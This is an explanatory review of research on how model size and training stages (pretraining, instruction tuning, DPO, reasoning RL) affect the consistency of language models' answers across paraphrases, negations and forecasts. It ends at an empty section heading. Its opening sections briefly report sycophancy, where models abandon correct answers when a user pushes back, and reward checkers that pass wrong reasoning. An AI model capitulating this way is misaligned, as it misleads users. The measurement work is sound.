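# How model size, instruction tuning and reasoning training change the consistency of language models' beliefs

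## What consistency means and which training stages can change it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it answers a factual question, it assigns a probability at each step to every token that could come next. The consistency of a model's beliefs is the degree to which its answers to related questions fit together. "Belief" here means what a model asserts or assigns probability to, without assuming that models have beliefs as people do. Developers train these models in stages, first on a very large body of text and then in several other ways on smaller, more selective data. Any of these stages can make a model's answers more or less consistent, and more consistent answers are not necessarily more accurate.

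### One question asked five ways

Suppose a user asks a model what the capital of Australia is, and the model answers Canberra. The user could instead have rephrased the question ("Which city is the Australian capital?"), negated it ("Is it true that Canberra is not the capital of Australia?"), added a wrong guess to the original question ("I think the answer is Sydney"), or challenged the model's answer ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right"). A model that has the fact and applies it reliably would answer "no" to the negated question and Canberra to all the others, but models often fail to do this.

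Paraphrase consistency is giving the same answer to questions that mean the same thing but are worded differently. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested it with fill-in-the-blank sentences, using 328 patterns for 38 relations such as a person's birthplace. They counted how often a model's answers to two patterns for the same fact were compatible, as a city and its country are but two different cities are not. They left relations with several right answers out of the consistency score, since a model that names Albania as a neighbour of Greece in one sentence and Bulgaria in the next has not contradicted itself. They measured correctness separately, so a model that always gives Sydney as Australia's capital is as consistent as one that always gives Canberra.

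Such a test needs paraphrases that preserve the question's meaning, because a rewording that changes the meaning should change the answer. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the paraphrases, then discarded any that failed either of two automatic checks on meaning. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and agreed that the two questions had the same meaning in 92–98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

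Logical consistency means that a model's answers to related questions can all be true together, and that the probabilities it gives don't contradict each other. Negation is the simplest case. A model contradicts itself if it says that Canberra is the capital of Australia and then agrees that Canberra is not the capital. A model that puts 80% on a statement and 50% on its negation is also inconsistent, because the two should sum to 100%. Consistent answers to paraphrases don't guarantee logical consistency, and Elazar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models tended to produce both a fact and its negation.

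The wrong guess and the "Are you sure?" objection test stability under pressure, and neither offers the model an argument. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) uses both wordings and treats them as separate tests, because the guess comes before the model has answered and the objection comes after. A flip is a change from the original answer to another one. Whether a user's claim causes a flip depends on the margin, which is how far the model's own answer led the rival answer before the claim, and on the push, which is how much of that lead the claim removed. Sycophancy is moving towards a user's stated view without a good reason, and capitulation is dropping an answer already given because the user objects. Changing a wrong answer is not a fault, so studies of pressure usually keep only the questions that the model first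 got right.

Some models write out a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. One kind of consistency can then be checked with a single question, because the final answer should match the trace's conclusion. For example, a response is inconsistent if the trace concludes Canberra but the final answer is Sydney.

### What each stage trains on and what it rewards

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI pretrained its Olmo 3 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, most of them from web pages and other existing documents. Training rewards the model for assigning high probability to the token that actually comes next. This produces a base model, which continues a text and has no particular tendency to answer a user. Elazar and colleagues observe that nothing in this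 process explicitly aims at consistency. The training text presumably states in many wordings that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but it also contains statements by people who think the capital is Sydney, and conversations in which a speaker backs down when someone doubts them. The model is trained to predict all of this text in the same way.

Post-training covers everything after pretraining. It usually starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example instructions and responses. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text is now a set of answers that the developers want it to imitate. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) fully documents one version of this stage and the two that follow it.

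Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements of which of two responses to a prompt is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model and instead adjusts the language model to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues made many of the pairs by comparing the instruction-tuned model's own responses with those of other models. Both methods rely on relative judgements, so if the preferred responses differ from the rejected ones in tone or readiness to agree, as well as in truth, the model can learn those differences too.

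Reasoning training is reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers reached after a long written chain of reasoning. It needs problems whose answers a program can check, usually from mathematics. It can also work with little data. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes using 3,995 problems with their checkers, after a preparatory round of supervised training on worked examples of reasoning. If the program checks only the final answer, a response with the right answer gets full reward even when its reasoning supports a different one. The Qwen developers screened for this mismatch in the preparatory round by removing examples whose reasoning and closing summary were inconsistent.

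In their standard forms, pretraining and instruction tuning score one text at a time, preference tuning scores two responses to the same prompt, and reasoning training scores each response with a checker. None of them compares a model's answers to different questions, so any effect they have on paraphrase or logical consistency is a side effect, perhaps of better factual knowledge or a more settled way of answering.

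### Dating a change to a stage

Most developers who publish a model release only the finished version, sometimes with the base model. If the finished model capitulates and the base model does not, an outsider cannot tell which part of post-training is responsible. Open pipelines also include checkpoints from the stages in between, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. Lambert and colleagues released checkpoints after instruction tuning, after DPO and after the final round of reinforcement learning, for models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. The Allen Institute's OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 families come with similar chains of checkpoints, and Olmo 3 also includes its training data. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists seven such chains from these families, with models of 1 to 32 billion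 parameters.

If researchers put identical questions to successive checkpoints of a model, any change that appears between two neighbours must have come from the training between them. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, did this with the Olmo 3 checkpoints and traced a rise in capitulation to the DPO stage. The official Tülu 3 checkpoints showed no such rise, so the comparison identifies the effect of one stage with one dataset, not the effect of DPO in general. It is still a large improvement on the earlier literature, in which, as Yao and colleagues recount, different studies had traced sycophancy to pretraining, instruction tuning and preference tuning.

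The stages are also less cleanly separated than the names of the checkpoints suggest:

- Olmo 3's base training includes a phase of 100 billion tokens, "midtraining", into which Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces. Its base model has therefore already trained on some of the material of the later stages.
- Olmo 3 has one branch that writes reasoning traces (Think) and one that answers directly (Instruct). *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) notes that the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model started its instruction tuning from the instruction-tuned Think checkpoint, not from the base model, so a difference between base and Instruct includes the effect of training on long traces.
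- The last stage of Tülu 3 and of Olmo 3 Instruct rewards verified answers, but on ordinary responses without a long trace. Evidence about reasoning training has to come from the Think branch, or from the RL-Zero models, for which the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The effect of model size is harder to isolate than that of a training stage, because developers rarely train small and large models from the same family alike. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the flagship models went through four stages of post-training, while the smaller ones learned mainly by distillation, which trains a model to reproduce the outputs of larger models. If a large Qwen3 model handles rewordings better than a small one, either its parameter count or its different post-training could explain the result. Models whose training is openly documented can also differ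 in more than size. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 went through post-training after the release of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, with separately chosen settings and a different reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built *Pythia*, a set of 16 base models, for controlled tests of scale. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were trained on public data in the same order, and have 154 public checkpoints each. Half were trained on a version of the data without near-duplicates, so isolating the effect of size requires comparing the eight models trained on the same version. But each model was trained on only about 300 billion tokens, roughly a twentieth of Olmo 3's pretraining, and none had any post-training. The best-controlled models for studying scale are therefore much weaker than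 the ones people now use, and most of the evidence on size and consistency in stronger models comes from comparisons where other factors vary along with pretraining scale.

### Why consistency needs accuracy beside it

Even a perfectly controlled comparison can mislead if it reports only how often answers agree. Take a question with k options in two wordings, and suppose that the model's answers to them are independent, so that the first tells nothing about the second. Let p be the probability of a correct answer in either wording, and let the errors spread evenly over the other k − 1 options. Both answers are correct with probability p². Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², and in that case the second error matches the first one time in k − 1. Hence:

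agreement = p² + (1 − p)² / (k − 1)

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses an expression of this form for the expected agreement between two different models, and the arithmetic is the same for one model asked twice. With four options, a model with p = 0.5 agrees with itself 33% of the time, and a model with p = 0.9 does so 81% of the time. The second model's two answers are no more dependent on each other than the first's. They agree more often because the model is right more often and each question has only one correct option.

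Expected agreement also depends on the number of options. At p = 0.5 the formula gives 33% for four options and 50% for two, so chance alone makes a model look more consistent on a yes/no test than on a four-option test. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about raw agreement rates and rescales them so that chance agreement scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. Goel and colleagues do the same with a baseline that also accounts for accuracy. They subtract the expected agreement from the observed agreement, then divide by 1 minus the expected agreement. This correction can reverse a ranking. If a model with 50% accuracy agrees with itself on 60% of four-option questions, and one with 90% accuracy does so on 88%, their corrected scores are 0.40 and 0.36, so the less accurate model scores slightly higher.

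Independence is only a baseline, because a model that has learned some capitals and not others will tend to be right on the same questions in both wordings. This raises agreement above what the formula predicts. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT-large, a pretrained model from 2018, was consistent on 65% of pairs where at least one wording produced the right answer, and on 48% where neither did. Agreement is also a less useful measure for very accurate models. If a model is right 90% of the time in each wording, agreement cannot fall below 80%, even when the two sets of errors never overlap. A stricter score partly avoids this problem by counting a fact only if the model gets it right in every wording. BERT-large did so for 30% of facts, compared with an accuracy of 48% with a single wording.

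A model can also give consistent answers without knowing the facts. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for a relation, regardless of the person or place in the sentence. It was 100% consistent but 23% accurate.

Real models come close to this when they decline to answer. Faghih and colleagues graded each response to SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They then measured how often the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across the rewordings. Of 13 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest mismatch rates, 1.8% and 2.6%. These two models declined 97% and 95% of the questions in the subset for which the researchers published a breakdown, and their accuracy on SimpleQA was below 1%. GPT-4.1, with 38% accuracy, had a mismatch rate of 14%. On TruthfulQA,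 a benchmark of common misconceptions, the two small models answered 45% and 31% of questions correctly, and their mismatch rates rose to 18% and 19%. The grading also misses some inconsistency, because a model that answers "Sydney" to one wording and "Melbourne" to the next, when both are wrong, gets the same grade twice and is counted as a match.

A model that says yes to everything gives the same answer when a user rewords a yes/no question, just as a model that knows the answer would. But it contradicts itself under negation, affirming both that Canberra is the capital of Australia and that it is not. A model that always refuses passes that test too, and its response doesn't change when the user suggests a wrong answer or asks "Are you sure?". Only its accuracy, or a count of how often it declines, distinguishes it from a model that knows the answer and keeps to it.

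## Larger models and reworded questions

In most tests, larger models answer paraphrased questions more consistently, but this doesn't necessarily mean that their answers depend less on wording. Larger models also usually answer more questions correctly, which alone makes their answers to paraphrases agree more often. Much of the increase in consistency disappears after a correction for accuracy.

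### Early tests on base models

Elazar and colleagues ran ParaRel, their 2021 fill-in-the-blank test, on a smaller and a larger version of three pretrained models, and the larger version was more consistent each time. Consistency rose from 58.5% to 61.1% for BERT, from 52.1% to 56.3% for RoBERTa, and from 49.8% to 52.1% for ALBERT. These gains are small compared with the differences between relations. For example, BERT-large scored 92% on capital cities and 44% on ownership. The test was easier than an open question because the models could choose only among plausible answers for each relation, such as cities for a birthplace.

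Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, repeated the test on much larger base models, Meta's LLaMA series. They first removed ambiguous duplicates from ParaRel, which left 30 relations and 21,830 facts. Consistency rose from 67% at 7 billion parameters to 68% at 13 billion, 70% at 33 billion and 71% at 65 billion. They also tested Atlas, a model that looks up 20 passages of text before it answers, which was 74% consistent at 330 million parameters and 77% at 880 million.

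They put the gain at about 1% per doubling of size for LLaMA and 3% for Atlas, and concluded that scaling LLaMA brings diminishing returns. The Atlas estimate rests on only two models. For LLaMA, the published figures show a roughly constant gain per doubling, so each added parameter contributes less. The last increase in size added 32 billion parameters for a gain of one percentage point.

Looking up text improved consistency more than size did. The smaller Atlas was slightly more consistent than a LLaMA model with almost 200 times as many parameters. When the researchers switched off Atlas's lookup, its consistency fell to 60%, although its developers had not trained it to work without lookup. Lookup probably helps because differently worded questions about the same fact tend to bring up similar passages, which give the model a common basis for its answers.

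LLaMA's accuracy rose from 67% to 75% over the same range, a larger gain than in its consistency. If answers to two wordings were independent and wrong answers rarely coincided, they would agree about as often as both were correct, which is 45% of the time for the smallest model and 56% for the largest. On those assumptions, the gain in accuracy alone would have raised agreement by about 11 points, but the observed rise was 4. The comparison is rough, because the researchers measured accuracy with only one pattern per relation. Still, the LLaMA results give no sign that the larger models were more consistent for any reason other than being right more often.

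### A test with free-form answers

ParaRel's sentences are short templates, and some of them are awkward English. Faghih and colleagues instead tested complete questions that models answered in their own words. They drew on four datasets:

- SimpleQA, with 1,129 short factual questions
- TruthfulQA, with 511 questions about common misconceptions
- GSM8K, with 989 grade-school maths problems
- MATH-500, with 152 harder maths problems

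The researchers prompted GPT-4.1-mini to write several paraphrases of each question, some with a structural change, such as reordered clauses or safe synonyms, and others in a particular tone, such as formal or casual. They dropped any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. To check that the meaning was unchanged, GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the paraphrase and the original asked for the same thing, and a second model tested whether each implied the other. On GSM8K, an average of 8.4 paraphrases per question passed these filters.

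The 13 models were four from OpenAI's GPT family, two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, and six sizes of Qwen3. All used deterministic decoding, which removes the random choice between possible next tokens. A model then gives the same response whenever it gets the same prompt, so differences between its responses to paraphrases come from the wording, not chance.

The main measure is the mismatch rate described earlier, which compares the grade for the original wording with the most common grade across the paraphrases. The maths datasets use only two grades, correct and incorrect.

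Suppose a model gets six of ten questions right in their original wording. After rewording, its most common result changes from right to wrong on one question and from wrong to right on another. Its accuracy stays at 60% because the loss and the gain cancel out, but its mismatch rate is 20% because two of the ten questions changed grade. Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern for Qwen3-1.7B on TruthfulQA, where accuracy was 16.9% before and after rewording but 23.1% of questions changed grade.

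Two further measures use the individual paraphrases. A_any is the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one wording, and A_strict is the share it gets right in every wording. In the example, suppose the model gets just one paraphrase wrong across the five questions with a stable "right" grade, and just one right across the three with a stable "wrong" grade. It is then right in at least one wording on eight questions and in every wording on four, so A_any is 80% and A_strict is 40%.

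### The Qwen3 series from 0.6B to 32B

The six Qwen3 models are the only family in the study that can be compared at several sizes. "Declined" in the table means the model did not try to answer the original question.

| Qwen3 model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K mismatch | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA declined | SimpleQA mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 62.7% | 17.7% | 0.0% | 90.3% | 9.1% |
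| 1.7B | 83.1% | 11.4% | 1.1% | 62.4% | 21.8% |
| 4B | 90.8% | 5.7% | 1.7% | 48.5% | 20.3% |
| 8B | 93.2% | 4.8% | 3.0% | 49.0% | 16.3% |
| 14B | 94.6% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 24.8% | 16.3% |
| 32B | 94.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% |

Mismatch falls from 17.7% to 4.1% on GSM8K, from 23.3% to 6.2% on MATH-500, and from 21.9% to 13.7% on TruthfulQA. The exception is SimpleQA, where mismatch more than doubles between the two smallest models, and the largest model's answers still change grade more often than the smallest's.

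Qwen3 models can answer with or without first writing a reasoning trace. The figures above are all from runs without a trace. The paper's main results table does not label the mode, but its values match the non-reasoning rows in the detailed results.

These models have also been post-trained, so the trend across released model sizes doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining scale. The five smaller models learned mainly by distillation, but the 32B model did not, so going from 14B to 32B changes the training method as well as the parameter count.

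Loose paraphrases do not seem to explain the GSM8K trend. When Faghih and colleagues kept only paraphrases that GPT-5 also judged equivalent, mismatch was 18.8% for the smallest model and 2.9% for the largest.

### Why SimpleQA looks different

Qwen3-0.6B has a low mismatch rate on SimpleQA because it seldom answered. In the original wording, it declined 90% of the questions and answered the rest incorrectly. After rewording, declining was its most common response on 98% of them, so nearly all of its mismatches are questions that it answered incorrectly at first and declined once reworded.

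The 1.7B model attempted many more questions, which gave it more opportunities to switch, but its answers were still almost always wrong. Even at 32B, the published flip rates imply that gaining or losing a correct answer accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points of mismatch. In the other 13, the model answered one version of the question incorrectly and declined the other. On SimpleQA, then, these models' mismatch rate mostly measures how consistently they decide whether to attempt an answer, rather than how reliably they recall facts.

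A similar effect makes GPT-4.1-mini look steadier than GPT-4.1. Its SimpleQA mismatch was 6.9%, against 13.9% for the full model, but its accuracy was only 15.7%, against 38.3%. The smaller model attempted almost every question and got 80% wrong, so its grade had little room to change.

The chance correction described earlier can separate these effects. Chance agreement here means how often the two grades would match if they were unrelated, given how often the model receives each grade. Qwen3-0.6B would match on 89% of SimpleQA questions by chance, because it nearly always declines, and it actually matched on 91%. For the 32B model the figures are 53% and 85%. Applying the correction to the grade shares that Faghih and colleagues published gives the following scores, which are not in their paper:

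| Qwen3 model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 1.7B | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 4B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 8B | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 14B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 32B | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

After the correction, SimpleQA is no longer an exception. Its consistency rises steeply up to 8B and then levels off. TruthfulQA shows a smaller gain over the same range. On GSM8K, where the raw improvement looked largest, little of that improvement remains. The 32B model scores about the same on SimpleQA and GSM8K, although its raw mismatch rates were 15.0% and 4.1%. Most of that difference came from how often each grade occurs on each benchmark. After the same correction, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini score almost the same on SimpleQA, at 0.76 and 0.79.

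### How much of the gain is accuracy

The mismatch rate compares the original question with a majority vote, which throws away some information about the individual paraphrases. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, developed a measure that uses all of them. Let θ be the share of a question's paraphrases that a model gets right, and let A be its accuracy over all questions. Their consistency score, P_C, is the probability that two paraphrases of the same question are either both right or both wrong:

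P_C = average of [θ² + (1 − θ)²]

For a given accuracy, P_C is lowest when every question has the same θ. It is then 1 − 2A(1 − A), which is 0.68 at 80% accuracy. It reaches 1 when the model gets each question either right in all wordings or wrong in all of them. Srikanth and colleagues locate a model between these extremes by the share of the variation in its correctness that is due to wording:

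share due to wording = average of [θ(1 − θ)] / [A(1 − A)]

The share is 0 if wording never matters, and 1 if all questions are equally hard and only the wording determines which attempts succeed. Two models with different accuracies can have the same share, which makes the share a useful control.

On GSM8K, P_C rises from 0.77 for Qwen3-0.6B to 0.91 for Qwen3-32B, but the minimum that each model's accuracy allows rises more, from 0.51 to 0.80. Larger Qwen3 models make fewer errors on these problems, but by this calculation wording accounts for a similar share of the remaining variation at all six sizes, between about 0.46 and 0.49.

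The raw improvement came from correct answers becoming much more stable with size. Of the GSM8K problems that Qwen3-0.6B solved in their original wording, 16.0% became wrong in the majority vote across paraphrases, compared with 3.2% for the 32B model. Errors stayed about as likely to turn into correct answers. Among the problems that each model first got wrong, the vote was right on 20.6% for the smallest model and 19.6% for the largest.

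These controls, like the grades, count two different wrong answers as consistent. Faghih and colleagues also compared the numerical answers directly and found that two paraphrases of a GSM8K problem produced different numbers 42% of the time for Qwen3-0.6B and 11% for Qwen3-32B. Combined with the correctness results, this implies that when both answers were wrong, they differed about 60% of the time for the smallest model and roughly 30% for the largest. The second estimate is imprecise because it depends on small, rounded figures, but the difference suggests that when both answers are wrong, larger models repeat the same one more often. This makes them more consistent but no more accurate. Some of these repeated errors may come from faulty problems or reference answers, which would make a model look wrong in the same way every time.

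### Right in one wording, wrong in another

Even the larger models get many questions right in only some wordings. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-32B answered 65.2% of the original questions correctly. It got 75.5% right in at least one wording (A_any) but only 44.1% right in all of them (A_strict). For Qwen3-0.6B, A_any was 43.1% and A_strict was 8.5%. Both scores improve greatly with size, but the gap between them barely narrows, from 35 percentage points to 31.

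The gap is widest for the 4B model, at 46 points, so it does not shrink steadily as models get larger either. Faghih and colleagues found the largest gaps at intermediate accuracy across their datasets. This is partly a result of how the gap is measured, because a model that gets almost everything right or wrong has few questions that it can get right in one wording and wrong in another.

A_any and A_strict also depend on the number of paraphrases, since adding one can't lower A_any or raise A_strict. The gap between them is therefore useful for comparing models on the same set of questions, but its size has no fixed meaning. The paper also gives two conflicting sets of A_strict values for the maths datasets. On GSM8K, for example, Qwen3-0.6B has 22.2% in one table and 46.1% in another, so the factual datasets are safer to rely on.

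Faghih and colleagues interpret A_any as latent knowledge, which a model has but does not always retrieve. They argue that a model is very unlikely to guess a free-form answer correctly by luck. This argument is more convincing for SimpleQA, where an answer might be an obscure name or date, than for TruthfulQA, where a model can often be right just by rejecting a popular belief. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of the original questions right, 49.2% in at least one wording and 25.0% in every wording. If A_any reflects knowledge, then on about one question in nine GPT-4.1 had the knowledge but answered the original wording incorrectly.

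They tried to recover this knowledge by having models paraphrase each question themselves before answering. On a subset of SimpleQA, six of seven models gave more correct answers, but incorrect answers usually increased much more because the models declined less often. Qwen3-8B's correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, while its incorrect answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3%. The method may help models retrieve a few more facts, but it mostly led Qwen3-8B to attempt questions it could not answer.

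### More pretraining data and newer models

Studies that vary the amount of pretraining data come closer to isolating the effect of pretraining than comparisons of finished models do. Srikanth and colleagues took five RoBERTa models pretrained on 1 million to about 30 billion tokens and fine-tuned each on the same examples of a reasoning task, in which the model decides whether a new sentence strengthens or weakens a conclusion. Accuracy and P_C both rose with every increase in pretraining data. The share of variation due to wording fell quickly up to 100 million tokens. Beyond that it hardly changed, so consistency improved only about as much as the gain in accuracy would predict.

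Elazar and colleagues had run ParaRel on models from the same series without fine-tuning them, and the pattern was less regular:

| Pretraining tokens | Accuracy | Consistency | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.2% | 37.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 million | 17.3% | 29.8% | 3.2% |
| 100 million | 22.1% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| 1 billion | 38.0% | 50.6% | 18.0% |

The model trained on the least data was the least accurate, but it was more consistent than the next two. It also had fewer parameters than the others, so the difference may not be due to data alone. Factual recall improved most between 100 million and 1 billion tokens, after the reasoning task had stopped showing gains beyond accuracy, so more data evidently does not affect every kind of question at the same rate. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and their results may not extend to pretraining on trillions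 of tokens. A cleaner test of size would give the same validated paraphrases to base models that differ only in parameter count, such as the Pythia models with matching training data.

Consistency also depends on who or what wrote the paraphrases. Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 paraphrases from people and 7,295 from language models, and checked all of them by hand. On three of their four datasets, RoBERTa was more consistent on the automatic paraphrases. People varied the words and sentence structure more, and the instructions let them add small details if the underlying problem stayed the same. The Qwen3 results rely on automatic paraphrases that also had to pass a strict test of equivalence, so Faghih and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds on the inconsistency that ordinary users would meet. These results don't show whether more varied wording would widen or narrow the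 gap between small and large models.

The evidence from a wider range of released models is more about accuracy than consistency. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models, most of them instruction-tuned, on six multiple-choice benchmarks with five automatic paraphrases of each question. Scores fell significantly on the reworded questions, but the ranking of the models stayed relatively stable. A model that leads on the original questions should therefore keep most of its lead after rewording, even if its answers change.

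GPT-4.1, the newest closed model that Faghih and colleagues tested, had a mismatch rate of 3.1% on GSM8K and 9.1% on TruthfulQA. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.1's size and has since released much stronger models, so these figures are weak evidence about how scale affects consistency in today's best models. GSM8K also leaves little room for improvement in accuracy or raw consistency, because GPT-4.1 and the three largest Qwen3 models already solve 93–95% of its problems in their original wording.

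## Larger models and logically related questions

More capable models contradict themselves less often on simple logical relations, such as the one between a statement and its negation. The evidence on conditional probabilities is mixed, and the results on preferences depend heavily on how researchers ask about and score them. Most of these comparisons involve models that differ in training as well as size. None of the comparisons shows that larger models are more coherent than would be expected from their better accuracy.

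### Three rules for related answers

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested models on forecasts of future events, whose outcomes nobody knew yet. A logical test can still find errors in such forecasts, because if two of them cannot both be right, at least one is wrong, although the test doesn't show which.

Negation gives the simplest rule:

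P(A) + P(not A) = 1

If a model gives a 70% chance of rain in Canberra tomorrow and a 40% chance of no rain, Fluri and colleagues score the violation as 0.1, the difference between the probabilities' sum and 1.

A conjunction, meaning that two things are both true, cannot be more probable than either of them alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

A model that puts 70% on rain and 80% on rain with strong wind breaks this rule, because every day with both is a day with rain. The rule also sets a lower limit: if the model puts 70% on rain and 60% on strong wind, it must put at least 30% on both, since the two probabilities add up to 130%. Any answer from 30% to 60% is acceptable, which makes this rule easier to satisfy than negation, where one probability fixes the other exactly.

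Monotonic forecasts concern quantities that can move in only one direction. The number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest cannot fall, so a model contradicts itself if it predicts 9,000 by 2032 and 8,800 by 2036. Fluri and colleagues asked for forecasts for five different years between 2025 and 2040 and calculated the rank correlation ρ between the forecasts and the years. For a growing quantity, the violation is (1 − ρ)/2, which is 0 if every forecast is higher than the last and 1 if the order is completely reversed. If two neighbouring forecasts are swapped and the rest are in order, the violation is only 0.05, however large the drop between them.

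### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as forecasters

Fluri and colleagues gave these tests to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, using 175 pairs of negated questions and 50 questions about monotonic quantities. They also wrote 51 sets of questions to test Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A:

P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A)

Both models reasoned step by step before answering, and the researchers took the median of several runs. They counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2.

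| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations | GPT-3.5-turbo, mean violation | GPT-4, mean violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Monotonic forecasts | 42.0% | 16.0% | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 0.28 | 0.25 |

GPT-4 was far more consistent on negation and monotonic forecasts, but on Bayes' rule it had only five fewer strong violations in 51 sets. The violation score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation, so a gap of just 0.04 reaches the cut-off for a strong violation. The high violation rates therefore don't mean that the models handled Bayes' rule worst.

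The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of size. OpenAI has not disclosed how many parameters either model has, and GPT-4, the later model, may also differ in its data and post-training.

Fluri and colleagues then tried to improve consistency by prompting each model to work out the opposite question first and answer both together. GPT-4's strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrased questions and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. GPT-3.5-turbo also became less consistent on paraphrases, but it improved on Bayes' rule. Some of these changes may be due to chance because there were so few questions, and the researchers call the result a small bit of evidence that improving consistency on one check need not improve it on the others.

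A later experiment further supports this conclusion. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a program that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusts its probabilities until they are consistent with each other. When they used the program on negation or paraphrases, the forecasts became more consistent on the check it was applied to, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

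### How much accuracy could explain

As with paraphrases, better accuracy alone makes answers consistent more often. If a model judges a statement and its negation independently, and is right about each with probability p, it contradicts itself whenever it is right about exactly one, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 42% at 70% accuracy and 18% at 90%. Similarly, if a model's forecasts for an event and its negation are both close to the actual outcome, they must sum to nearly 1, as the negation rule requires. Fluri and colleagues could not measure this effect because the events in their questions had not happened yet.

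Paleka and colleagues could compare consistency with accuracy because their questions had been resolved by August 2024. They took some from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles. They tested eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on ten logical rules. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better.

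The paper measured inconsistency by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. This measure penalises contradictions more heavily when the probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. For example, forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its negation miss a total of 100% by 10 points, as do forecasts of 89% and 1%. By the paper's formula, the guaranteed profit is about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

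The table shows how strongly violations of three rules correlated with the Brier score across the forecasters. A positive number means better forecasters were more consistent. The last column shows whether a model would pass by answering 50% to every question.

| Rule | Platform questions | News questions | Constant 50% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
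| Conditional probability: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |

Consistency on negation was an unreliable guide to accuracy, and on the news questions the forecasters that were more consistent on negation were somewhat less accurate. The last column suggests that this is because a model can do well on negation by keeping its forecasts close to 50%, whatever the event. Such a model fails the conditional rule, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. Consistency on conditional probabilities is harder to achieve without a good forecast, which may be why it followed accuracy so closely.

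These results also qualify the small gain on Bayes' rule in 2023. Among the 2024 models, better forecasters had more consistent conditional probabilities. But Paleka and colleagues point out that stronger models tend to be better at both tasks, so the correlation doesn't show that coherence improves independently of accuracy. It also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because it pools the Llama 3.1 models (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) with models from other developers.

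Contradictions remained common even in strong models of the time. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, violated the negation rule on 58% of the platform questions and the conjunction rule on 24%. These rates can't be compared with GPT-4's 10.9% because Paleka and colleagues counted much smaller violations. The smallest they counted was equivalent to forecasting 50% for an event and 60% for its negation.

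Models also contradict themselves about settled facts. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes fact-checking work by Ghosh and colleagues that tested whether models' judgements obeyed the rules for "and", "or" and "if … then". Mainstream models were often inconsistent on complex statements. The proposed remedy was supervised fine-tuning on examples that included relevant facts, rather than a larger model.

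### Preferences and a single ranking

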